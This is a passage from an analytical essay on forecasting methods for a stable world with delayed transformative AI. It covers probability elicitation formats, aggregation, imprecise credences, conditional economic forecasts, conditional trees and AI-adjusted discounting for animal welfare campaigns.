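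However, Murphy's reply doesn't fully answer the objection to the design. A panellist who expected AI to stall in 2026 and one who expected everything in the slow scenario to happen would both have chosen "slow". Anyone estimating the chance of late AI needs to tell the two apart.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The answer format can matter even more than the question's wording. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a survey of several hundred members of the public that accompanied the institute's 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same group some events of known probability, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in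 X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively.

The first of those changes is a factor of 750,000, but it doesn't show which answer was better. When the institute removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

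Percentages may push answers up in a similar way. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. Examples of known risks can help counter this. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual chance of about 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, and Karger did not yet know whether examples improve forecasts on average, or how much they would move experts and superforecasters.

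An error of this size is unlikely in the estimate for a stable world with late AI, because most forecasters give that scenario somewhere between a few percent and a little over half. It is more likely in the estimates for the rare events that feed into it. A forecaster who answers 1% for an engineered pandemic because it is the smallest percentage that comes to mind, and does the same for nine other disasters, lowers the probability of a calm world by about ten percentage points without much thought.

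Other formats cause smaller distortions. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who supplied the numbers for a Bayesian network about cancer of the oesophagus. When they had to mark several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look attractive. Another method was to ask them to imagine 100 patients. Asking them to choose between lotteries took too long for a network that needed thousands of numbers.

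The format of a probability can also confuse readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some people think a 1-in-700 risk is greater than a 1-in-500 risk because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving the same figure in two forms, such as "5%, or 5 out of every 100".

Wording also affected specialists' answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,321 of them gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another 661 estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is a narrower version of the first, so it can't be more likely. As with the invasion of Poland, naming a cause seems to have made the outcome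 more believable.

### Median and mean

The same 1,321 researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Forecasts from 89 people on Metaculus in autumn 2024 happened to have the same median and mean, for a question about reaching 2050 without AGI or a major global conflict. A planner who sees only the median may well ignore the scenario, even though the mean is about the chance of rolling a six with one die.

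The gap arises because a minority gave much higher answers. If each forecaster counts equally, at least 45 of the 89 gave 5% or less, so the other 44 must have averaged at least 28%. The median would be the same whether those 44 had all said 6% or all said 90%.

Which figure to use depends on why those forecasters disagree with the rest. Someone who thinks each of the 89 is equally likely to have the right view of the world should use the mean, because it is the probability they would get by picking a forecaster at random and adopting that person's credence. Someone who suspects that many of the high answers came from visitors who moved a slider without reading the conditions should prefer the median. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, it gives 9%, while the ordinary mean gives about 26%.

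A drawback of the median is that the median probabilities for a partition may not sum to 100%. Suppose three forecasters each give 90% to a different one of three outcomes, and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 5%, so the medians sum to 15% although one of the outcomes must happen. The mean for every outcome is one third, so the means sum to 100%.

Averaging forecasters' answers before multiplying them can misstate the group's average credence in a joint scenario. Suppose one forecaster gives late AI 20%, and a stable and calm world 30% if AI is late, while another gives 80% and 90%. Their credences in the joint scenario are 6% and 72%, which average 39%. Averaging each condition first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, which is too low because the forecaster who gives late AI a higher probability also gives stability a higher probability if AI is late.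 A survey of joint scenarios should therefore multiply each person's answers together before averaging across people, or ask each person for the joint probability directly.

### What "5 to 35 percent" can mean

A single average hides the disagreement behind it, so many forecasters report a range instead. But "5 to 35 percent" has at least four common meanings:

| What the range describes | What the 5% and 35% are | What might narrow it |
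|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in a group | Low and high answers from different people | Discussion among them |
| One person's imprecise credence | The ends of a set of probabilities, none of which the person prefers | Better evidence |
| Sensitivity to assumptions | Results calculated from pessimistic and optimistic inputs | Settling the inputs |
| Resilience | Where one person's credence might move after more thought or news | Doing the thinking or waiting for the news |

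Disagreement and resilience are especially easy to confuse. Everyone in a group might say 20%, yet each might move to 35% or 5% after the next election. In the institute's 2022 tournament, by contrast, the groups disagreed and many people held their views firmly. According to 80,000 Hours, months of debate moved AI experts' probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Neither group expected the other's arguments to settle the matter. A range of 0.38–3% would not show how firmly many people held the views at each end.

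All of these ranges differ from the margin of error in an opinion poll, which a pollster can shrink by interviewing more voters. Surveying another thousand experts about 2050 would measure the average opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't add to the evidence behind those opinions.

A range based on assumptions has a further weakness, which is that it covers only the assumptions someone thought to vary. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

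P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

"Probing the Improbable" uses risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case, because critics feared that the particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. When physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake can easily be larger than the calculated risk. The estimate is then a poor guide to the actual danger, even if it is probably correct.

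Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is a less extreme example of the same effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that their ten-step argument is sound, and would otherwise give such AI a 20% chance. The reader's credence should then be 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.4%, which is about six times the published figure. Two percentage points of that come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The correction is usually much smaller for a joint scenario near 20%, unless the alternative view is very different.

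### Multiplying ranges

Forecasters often put a range on each condition and then multiply the ranges. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7–0.9 to democratic stability, 0.6–0.8 to no major shock if democracies survive, and 0.1–0.5 to late AI if both of those hold. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the range for the joint scenario is about 0.04–0.36. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.168.

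That range is correct if the intervals are strict limits and the forecaster has no view about where the right values lie inside them. It is also reasonable if one mistake, such as general complacency, might push all three estimates the same way. But it overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because the three estimates are then unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. In that case, if every value in each interval is equally plausible, 90% of the products fall between about 0.07 and 0.28.

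The range shrinks further if the errors are in opposite directions. A forecaster may be unsure how disaster-prone the coming decades will be, and may think that late AI is more likely in a more disaster-prone world. The low values for stability and calm then go with the high value for late AI, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The opposite combination gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.07. The resulting range is 0.07–0.21, less than half as wide as the original.

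Most of the width of the joint probability range comes from the estimates for late AI. With late AI fixed at 0.3, varying democracy and shocks across their ranges gives a joint probability of 0.13–0.22. With those two fixed at their midpoints, varying late AI across its range gives 0.06–0.28. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on AI timelines first.

### The case for an imprecise credence

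Some philosophers think a range can be more than a summary of several numbers. They hold that a person with weak evidence should have a set of credences instead of a single one. Each member of the set obeys the rules of probability, and the person updates all of them when new evidence arrives.

An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 helps explain the appeal of reporting a range. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If they had a single credence in drawing red from the second urn, it would have to be below 50% to explain the preference when red wins, and above 50% to explain it when black wins. Defenders of imprecise credences, such as the philosopher James Joyce, argue that the two urns call for different states of mind, because having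 a credence of exactly 50% for both would ignore how much more we know about the first.

The evidence about 2050 resembles the second urn. Suppose someone can't choose between a prize they win only if the world is stable and transformative AI arrives late, and a 20% chance of the same prize in a fair lottery. If their credence in that scenario were exactly 20%, raising the lottery's chance to 21% should make them prefer the lottery. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that no single number describes what they believe.

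The main objection to holding a range of credences concerns how someone with that range should act. The philosopher Adam Elga published a well-known version in 2010, using two bets offered one after the other. To adapt it to a credence of 5 to 35%, suppose the first bet pays $85 if the stable scenario holds and loses $15 if it doesn't. The second loses $75 if the scenario holds and pays $25 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $10 whatever happens. But the first bet is unfavourable at 5% and the second at 35%, so a cautious person with the whole range may refuse both and miss the $10. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one, because the first is favourable above 15% and the second below 25%.

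Defenders reply that a sensible person who knows about both offers would consider them together. This reply works when the offers come as a pair, but choices about the long-term future are spread across decades and institutions, and nobody announces the second offer in advance.

A stranger problem is that new information can make a credence less precise. For example, an oracle who knows whether the stable scenario will hold might toss a fair coin out of sight and reveal only that it landed heads if the scenario holds and tails if it doesn't. Before her message, a forecaster's credence in heads was 50%. Afterwards, heads is exactly as likely as the scenario, so the credence becomes 5 to 35%. If she had said the reverse, it would have become 65 to 95%. Either message turns a precise credence into a wide range. Joyce and others accept this result because the message ties the coin to something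 we know very little about.

Someone who finds it absurd to say exactly 20% should also find it no easier to defend a range with ends at exactly 5% and exactly 35%. I think imprecise credences work best as a description of how people feel about weak evidence. They help much less when people have to choose, because every rule for acting on a range either reduces it to something like a single number or permits choices like refusing both of Elga's bets.

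### Resilience in place of vagueness

Lewis (2023) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that someone whose best guess is 0.37 should report that number and say how easily it might change. For example, they could add that an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two, or that its standard error is about 0.1. This addresses the usual worry that a single number sounds too certain, without discarding information as rounding to "fairly unlikely" would.

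A statement of how resilient a credence is has to be consistent with the credence itself. A forecaster who expects their credence to rise on average should already have raised it. If a credence of 0.37 may either double to 0.74 or halve to 0.185, halving must be twice as likely as doubling for the expected future credence to equal 0.37.

The small Bayesian network for the joint scenario puts its probability at 19%, rising to 47% if governments agree on a long slowdown. Since the network gives such an agreement a 17% chance, the probability without one must be about 13%. Reporting all three probabilities takes little more space than reporting "5 to 35%", and it lets readers know to watch for news of a slowdown agreement.

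One objection is that a precise figure suggests expertise. If a stranger in a pub puts the chance of a famine in Sudan at 12.4%, listeners will assume he is an expert, because few other people would use a decimal. A caveat may not undo that impression. Rounding to 12% and still stating how resilient the estimate is seems a fair compromise, because the decimal is rarely useful enough to justify making the speaker sound more authoritative than he is.

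Rounding much further makes forecasts measurably less accurate. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues published a test on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. They replaced each forecast with a coarser value that matched a phrase such as "unlikely", and accuracy consistently fell, even with the categories that US intelligence agencies recommended. This is good evidence against vague words in general. But those forecasts concerned events that people could soon check, so the result doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 19% from 22% for a world in 2050.

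### Words and official scales

Governments that prefer words often publish a scale that gives each phrase a numerical meaning. The scales differ, as three prominent ones show. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses overlapping categories, so the table gives the narrowest that applies:

| Probability | UK intelligence | US intelligence | IPCC |
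|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Between two categories | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 19% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | About as likely as not |

Readers can translate a report's probability words into numbers if they have its scale in front of them, but most don't look it up. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but readers tend to take it to mean 65–75%. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested words, numbers, and both together on 1,202 people. With numbers, alone or alongside words, people's interpretations agreed better with an official-style scale on all three measures than with words alone, and people distinguished low probabilities from high ones more clearly.

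US intelligence analysts and the IPCC also state their confidence in a judgment separately from its likelihood. These confidence ratings are a rough official measure of resilience. Readers who see "unlikely, with low confidence" can at least tell that the judgment may change, though not by how much or in response to what.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The IPCC has been much more reluctant to attach likelihoods to whole scenarios. In 2000 it published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then have to guess the odds, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on what people choose to do, so their probability is unlike that of a physical quantity such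 as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

Schneider's fear later proved justified. Many studies described a later scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", although it required an enormous expansion of coal. By 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters were arguing that the scenario was increasingly implausible and the label misleading. Its developers had never called it the most likely future, but they hadn't given it a probability, so readers assumed one.

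Organisations that write AI scenarios have mostly followed the climate example, describing scenarios without assigning probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science describes five scenarios for 2030, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It intends them for testing policies and treats estimating their likelihood as out of scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve.

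There are also sound technical reasons not to assign probabilities to the five scenarios. They are not a partition, since the real future may combine several or pass from one to another. They assume that the UK government does not intervene, so any probability would be conditional on that. The team also did not choose them for their likelihood. For the original set, published in 2025, the team combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways, cut these to 13 plausible combinations, and had experts vote for the five that seemed most diverse and informative.

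The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it, so that policymakers would take each possibility seriously instead of asking which was more probable. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can triple the speed of AI research, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. It said it left out worlds where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policy, not because those worlds were unlikely.

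CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. The scenario closest to delayed transformative AI is "A bright winter", in which AI reaches technical limits and becomes part of ordinary life by 2029. It includes a crash in AI shares and a trade war between the United States and China, so even this mild scenario might not meet a strict condition for economic stability.

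Both organisations still make some judgements about probability. CFG needed some idea of what is probable to discard implausible combinations, and one of its main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely. The Government Office for Science says that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030 and expects the market for the most advanced systems to stay highly concentrated. These forecasts would be easier to assess if they came with numerical probabilities.

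A panel could leave the five British scenarios without probabilities and instead forecast the level of AI capability in 2030. The scenarios fall into three levels: better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, equal to most humans at most tasks, and better than experts at virtually all. With sharper boundaries, these levels would form a partition, and the panel could give each one a probability. The results might surprise people who assume the middle level is the safe guess. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. On the same assumption, its probability for the top level by 2030 must be at least 35%.

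Planners can also calculate how probable the scenario must be to justify a decision, then compare that threshold with the range. Suppose a city is considering a training college that would gain £10 million if the world stays stable and AI comes late, and lose £30 million otherwise. The college is worth building only if the scenario's probability is above 75%, so any credence between 5 and 35% rules it out, and the city needn't agree on an exact figure. If the college would instead gain £40 million or lose £10 million, the threshold is 20%, in the middle of the range, and the city needs to know why the credences vary. If the range reflects uncertainty that next year's news might resolve, waiting could be worthwhile. If it reflects a disagreement that has persisted through years of argument, the city will have to decide whom to believe.

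## Using the scenario as an assumption to trace consequences

People can work out together what would follow from a stable world with late AI even if they disagree about how likely it is. Economists recently made many conditional forecasts of this kind about AI, and their answers also suggest that people easily slip assumptions into forecasts meant to be unconditional.

### The US economy under three assumptions

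*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050 given everything they believed, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

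The scenarios are close to those in the disputed LEAP question, but this time respondents gave the probability that each would get the most votes from a panel, not its share of the votes. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and AI agents can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive.

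The economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The table shows some of their median forecasts. The fourth column averages the three conditional forecasts using those probabilities as weights, and the last column gives the economists' answer without any assumption:

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | No assumption |
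|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Work hours that use generative AI, 2050 | 25% | 45% | 62% | 40% | 40% |

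Even in the rapid scenario, the growth forecasts for 2050 look fairly ordinary, with a median of 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI specialists. In their written reasons, economists often pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that chips, power stations and an ageing population would hold growth back. Karger and colleagues also suspect that some respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

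The sample is small, so the detailed results are fragile. The economists who answered were younger and more likely to be European than the invited group as a whole, so the team gave extra weight to under-represented groups. In the rapid scenario, that adjustment alone lowered the median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 from 58% to 55%.

### Disagreement about effects

Economists disagree about growth in 2030 mainly because they expect different growth in the same AI scenario, rather than because they disagree about how likely the scenarios are. Karger and colleagues found this when they tested economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that economists who disagree about growth disagree mainly about how good AI will get. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and divided the total variance into parts. Economists' own uncertainty about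 growth within a given scenario accounted for 79% of the variance, disagreement with one another about growth in the same scenario for 16%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were for only 0.3%.

The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of the two is likelier contributes to the 16%. Economists disagreed widely, with the middle half giving the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point, which explains only a small part of the 16%.

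A better objection is that the rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capability. One economist may picture AI slightly better than the best programmers and another may picture superintelligence, and the calculation would treat their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The survey also included few people with views like those of the AI Futures Project. The finding therefore applies to this group of economists and doesn't conflict with the evidence that people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

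METR found a similar pattern in an August 2025 pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The specialists gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the figures were 20.5% and 18%, so the shared assumption removed most of the disagreement. The groups also disagreed about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling in a year. The specialists gave a median of more than 18% to each of four such events, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close this gap.

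With 18 people this result is only suggestive, but it fits the larger survey. Members of a planning committee who agree to assume late AI may therefore still disagree about what the economy or the government would look like in such a world.

### Do the parts match the whole?

The weighted averages in the table apply the law of total probability, which also lies behind the expected-evidence check on AI forecasters. For three scenarios it is:

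P(A) = P(A | slow) × P(slow) + P(A | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(A | rapid) × P(rapid)

The same rule holds for averages, such as expected growth. In the table, output growth passes the check almost exactly, but labour productivity in 2030 doesn't. The conditional forecasts average 2.4%, while the economists' unconditional forecast was 2.0%. Only weights that make slow progress certain would bring the average down to 2.0%, because that is the forecast for the slow scenario and the other two are higher.

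That doesn't prove that any economist was inconsistent, because the rule applies to means and these are medians. Suppose three economists each give slow and fast progress an even chance. The first expects growth of 2% either way. The second expects 2% if progress is slow and 4% if it is fast. The third expects 0% and 4%. If they are consistent, their overall forecasts are 2%, 3% and 2%. The median forecast is 2% for slow progress and 4% for fast, which average 3%, but the median overall forecast is 2%. Consistent economists can therefore produce a larger gap than the one in the survey.

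Some real inconsistency is still likely. The survey team invited economists, AI specialists and superforecasters whose answers looked odd to revise them. If someone's overall forecast still lay outside the range of their three conditional forecasts, the team dropped it. A person who answered 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.0% overall would have passed this check. The team also compared each overall forecast with the weighted average of the conditional forecasts, but flagged it only if the difference was more than five times the overall forecast. An overall forecast of 2% would have been flagged only if the average exceeded 12%.

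A different test produced more failures. Someone who thinks rapid progress is fairly likely, and is very unsure how it would affect growth, can't be very sure about growth overall. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions broke this rule, though the shape of the fitted curves may explain some of those failures.

Economists asked for an overall forecast may have arrived at 2.0% by starting from the 2025 productivity growth rate of 1.94% a year and adjusting it very little. When asked to imagine rapid progress, the same economists would have thought much harder about AI. If that is what happened, they implicitly assumed slow progress in their overall forecast, even though they considered it less likely than not.

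### A slow scenario is not yet late AI

The slow column is the closest thing in the survey to a forecast for a world with late AI, but its assumption covers AI only up to 2030, and a great deal could happen in the following twenty years. Progress could also be moderate rather than slow until 2030 and then stall, which would count as late AI by most definitions. The slow scenario doesn't require political stability either. The economists listed wars, trade disputes and political instability among their reasons for expecting modest growth, so their forecasts already allow for some futures in which stability breaks down.

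Someone would have to ask directly about a stable world with late AI, specifying dates and thresholds. Expected growth in that world should be somewhat higher than in the slow column, because the stability conditions exclude wars and depressions.

Conditional forecasts have an advantage when the evidence changes, because a reader can change the scenario weights without asking the economists again. The economists finished answering just as tests showed AI completing 12-hour software tasks about half the time, and the slow scenario is harder to believe now than it was then. Weights of 10% on slow, 50% on moderate and 40% on rapid raise expected growth in 2030 only from 2.5% to 2.8%. A reader who finds that too low disagrees with the economists about how AI affects growth, which changing the weights can't resolve.

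### Learning that AI is late and making it late

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. The economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% in the rapid scenario, and to 59.2% in the slow one, mostly because the population is ageing. In an adult population of about 270 million, the 4.2-point difference is 11 million people, which the team rounded down. They warn that this isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect, because worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too. For example, a war that cut off the supply of chips might slow AI progress, but it would also affect employment directly.

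Learning that AI is late gives evidence about whatever might have delayed it, but intervening to make AI late leaves those other causes unchanged. Similarly, a doctor who hears that a patient has stayed home from work all week should suspect that the patient is ill, but ordering a healthy patient to stay home doesn't make them ill. Statisticians write the probability of B after an intervention that brings about A as P(B | do(A)), to distinguish it from P(B | A), the probability of B after learning A.

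The small Bayesian network for the joint scenario shows how large the difference is. In it, a long agreed slowdown is twice as likely without a major shock as with one. Learning that governments have agreed therefore raises the probability of avoiding a shock from 70% to 82%, and the probability of the whole scenario becomes 0.82 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 47%. Now suppose that a campaign brings about an agreement that would not have happened otherwise. The campaign does not change the probability of a shock, so the first factor stays at 70%, and the result is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 40%. On a diagram of the network, an intervention deletes the arrows into the event and keeps the arrows out of it.

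A campaigner who used the 47% would exaggerate what the campaign could achieve. In other cases the mistake runs the other way. The forecaster who expected disasters thought that only 40% of late-AI worlds would be stable and calm, because wars and crashes caused so many of the delays. An official who used that 40% to argue against a slowdown treaty would be blaming the treaty for wars that had nothing to do with it. (If slowing down also prevents some of the shocks that AI would cause, the network needs another arrow, and the case for the treaty gets stronger.)

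The cause of the delay also affects what people should do next. Suppose it is 2040 and transformative AI has not arrived. If researchers have hit a technical limit, nobody can say when the next breakthrough will come, and a student could reasonably begin ten years of medical training. If a treaty is holding back systems that companies already know how to build, the delay could end within months of a government leaving the treaty, so the student needs to judge whether the treaty will last more than how AI research will progress.

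### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a method called conditional trees, which is meant to find questions whose answers would help a forecaster tell early which scenario is unfolding. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of some distant event, then asks which event in the next few years would change that probability most. The expert must think the nearer event at least 10% likely. The interviewer then asks the expert to assume that it has happened and to name the next event that would matter, and repeats this along each branch.

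The usual measure of a question's worth is its value of information, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. Let p be the probability of the distant event, q the probability that the answer to the question is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of the distant event after a yes and after a no. Then:

Value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a probability is 0 or 1 and highest, at one bit, when it is 50%. Under the formula, a question about a dramatic event is worth little if the event almost certainly won't happen. In the small network, asking whether governments will agree on a long slowdown is worth about 0.065 bits, since the answer moves the probability of the joint scenario from 19% to either 47% or 13%. Asking about an event that would rule out the scenario but has a one in a thousand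 chance of happening is worth about 0.0003 bits, some 200 times less.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and had eight superforecasters estimate how much the answer to each question would change their forecast. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

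The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people had written the popular questions for their own interest and not as clues to extinction. There were also only eight forecasters, and they were sceptics about AI risk. They got the most use from questions about concrete harm, such as whether AI would cause many deaths and governments would respond badly. The experts who worried more about AI put more weight on whether researchers had learned to align it. People with different views may therefore need to watch for different things. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions are too much work for most purposes.

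Language models could do some of that work, although the ones tested so far were not very good at it. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models to write, for each, a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day period. They measured how far the market price moved around the time the smaller question resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment picked in hindsight. Better models wrote more informative questions, so newer ones would probably score higher.

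Small changes in a question's wording greatly affected how much its answer moved the forecast. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already adjusted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. Someone watching for delayed transformative AI faces the same choice between an early sign and an official confirmation. For example, a treaty's ratification might be much less informative than the first serious negotiations.

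### Official projections

Government agencies regularly publish conditional forecasts, usually without describing them that way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on the budget, openly states that it generally assumes current laws will stay the same. This gives legislators a fixed baseline for measuring a bill, though everyone involved knows the laws will change. It is harder to find an estimate of the probability that Congress will still be writing the laws in 2050, or that people will still earn most of their income by working.

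The CBO projects that about 62.2% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the economists' survey. The economists' median forecast was 58.3% overall and 59.2% if AI progress is slow. The CBO's figure is three points above even the slow-progress forecast, a difference of about 8 million people. Most of the gap between the CBO and the economists can't come from assumptions about AI, and presumably reflects different views about ageing, immigration and retirement. Not every difference between an official projection and an independent forecast is due to the neglect of AI.

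The forecasts of output growth have a different problem. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast for 2025–2029 with nine others from agencies, banks and consultancies, and eight of the nine lay between 1.9% and 2.1%. Individual forecasters are less certain than that narrow spread suggests, since the typical economist in the survey gave an 80% range of 1% to 4%. Institutions that start from the same recent data and the same idea of a normal future will produce similar numbers, so their agreement is weak evidence of how likely that future is.

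Population projections work in much the same way. A demographer starts with the number of people of each age and applies assumed rates of birth, death and migration year by year. The high and low versions usually differ in the birth rate. If death rates decline smoothly in every version, they all assume that no great war or pandemic occurs, and the range between high and low doesn't cover that possibility. A planner can still use the projection by treating it as conditional on neither occurring. This becomes a problem if the planner gives the assumed world a credence of 20% and has no projection for the other 80%.

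### Work that pays off only if AI is late

Some charities have begun to ask how much of their work depends on this assumption. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and Ben_West, 2025) considers campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A restaurant chain's promise helps hens for as long as the chain keeps it, but after AI has transformed the economy, the chain and even farms may no longer exist. The review therefore recommends counting the benefits that arrive before the transformation and valuing later ones at about zero unless there is a specific reason to think they will last.

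They allow that actions today could affect animals afterwards, but argue that nobody can predict the direction of the effect, so the good and bad possibilities roughly cancel. They give the same answer to the argument that the future could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them is worth a lot. They make an exception for decisions that could become permanent, such as a law requiring the state to keep buying farm products that nobody wants.

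One charity's analysis treated such promises as relevant for a median of 37 years, but an alternative that discounts for AI gives nine. Lizka and Ben_West suggest a crude discount of about 10% a year, in work they describe as the product of a two-day sprint. If a promise would otherwise last 37 years and each year brings a 10% chance that AI makes it irrelevant, its expected useful life is about nine years, close to the alternative estimate.

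But 10% a year is itself quite a strong forecast, since it leaves only an 8% chance of reaching 2050 without a transformation. Someone who puts that chance at 30% should use about 5% a year, which makes the promise worth about 16 years. A charity choosing between a quick campaign and a slow one could easily decide differently depending on which rate it uses.

The essay *the future will be weirder than that* takes the stronger position that either AI progress slows down, through a natural limit or a deliberate choice, or superintelligence makes the world so strange that factory farming can't survive. On this view, factory farming can't continue alongside transformative AI, so ordinary campaigns for farm animals matter in the long run only if transformative AI is delayed. This seems too strong for the weaker definitions of transformative AI. Metaculus forecasters expect fast economic growth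 and far fewer people in work five years after AGI, but people in that world would presumably still buy animal products.

The reason for the delay also matters. Lizka and Ben_West note that someone might think AI stalls mostly in worlds where a nuclear war has wrecked scientific progress. The same war could wreck animal advocacy, so a charity that counts on late AI should give its work full value only in the late-AI worlds where it could still operate.

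### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

The most likely scenario isn't always the best one to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each arrival date from its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that date proved right. People often argue that early arrival offers more leverage, because few people are working on the dangers now and they are close to the leading companies. The paper responds that later arrival allows time to train people, build organisations and learn more, and gives governments longer to react.

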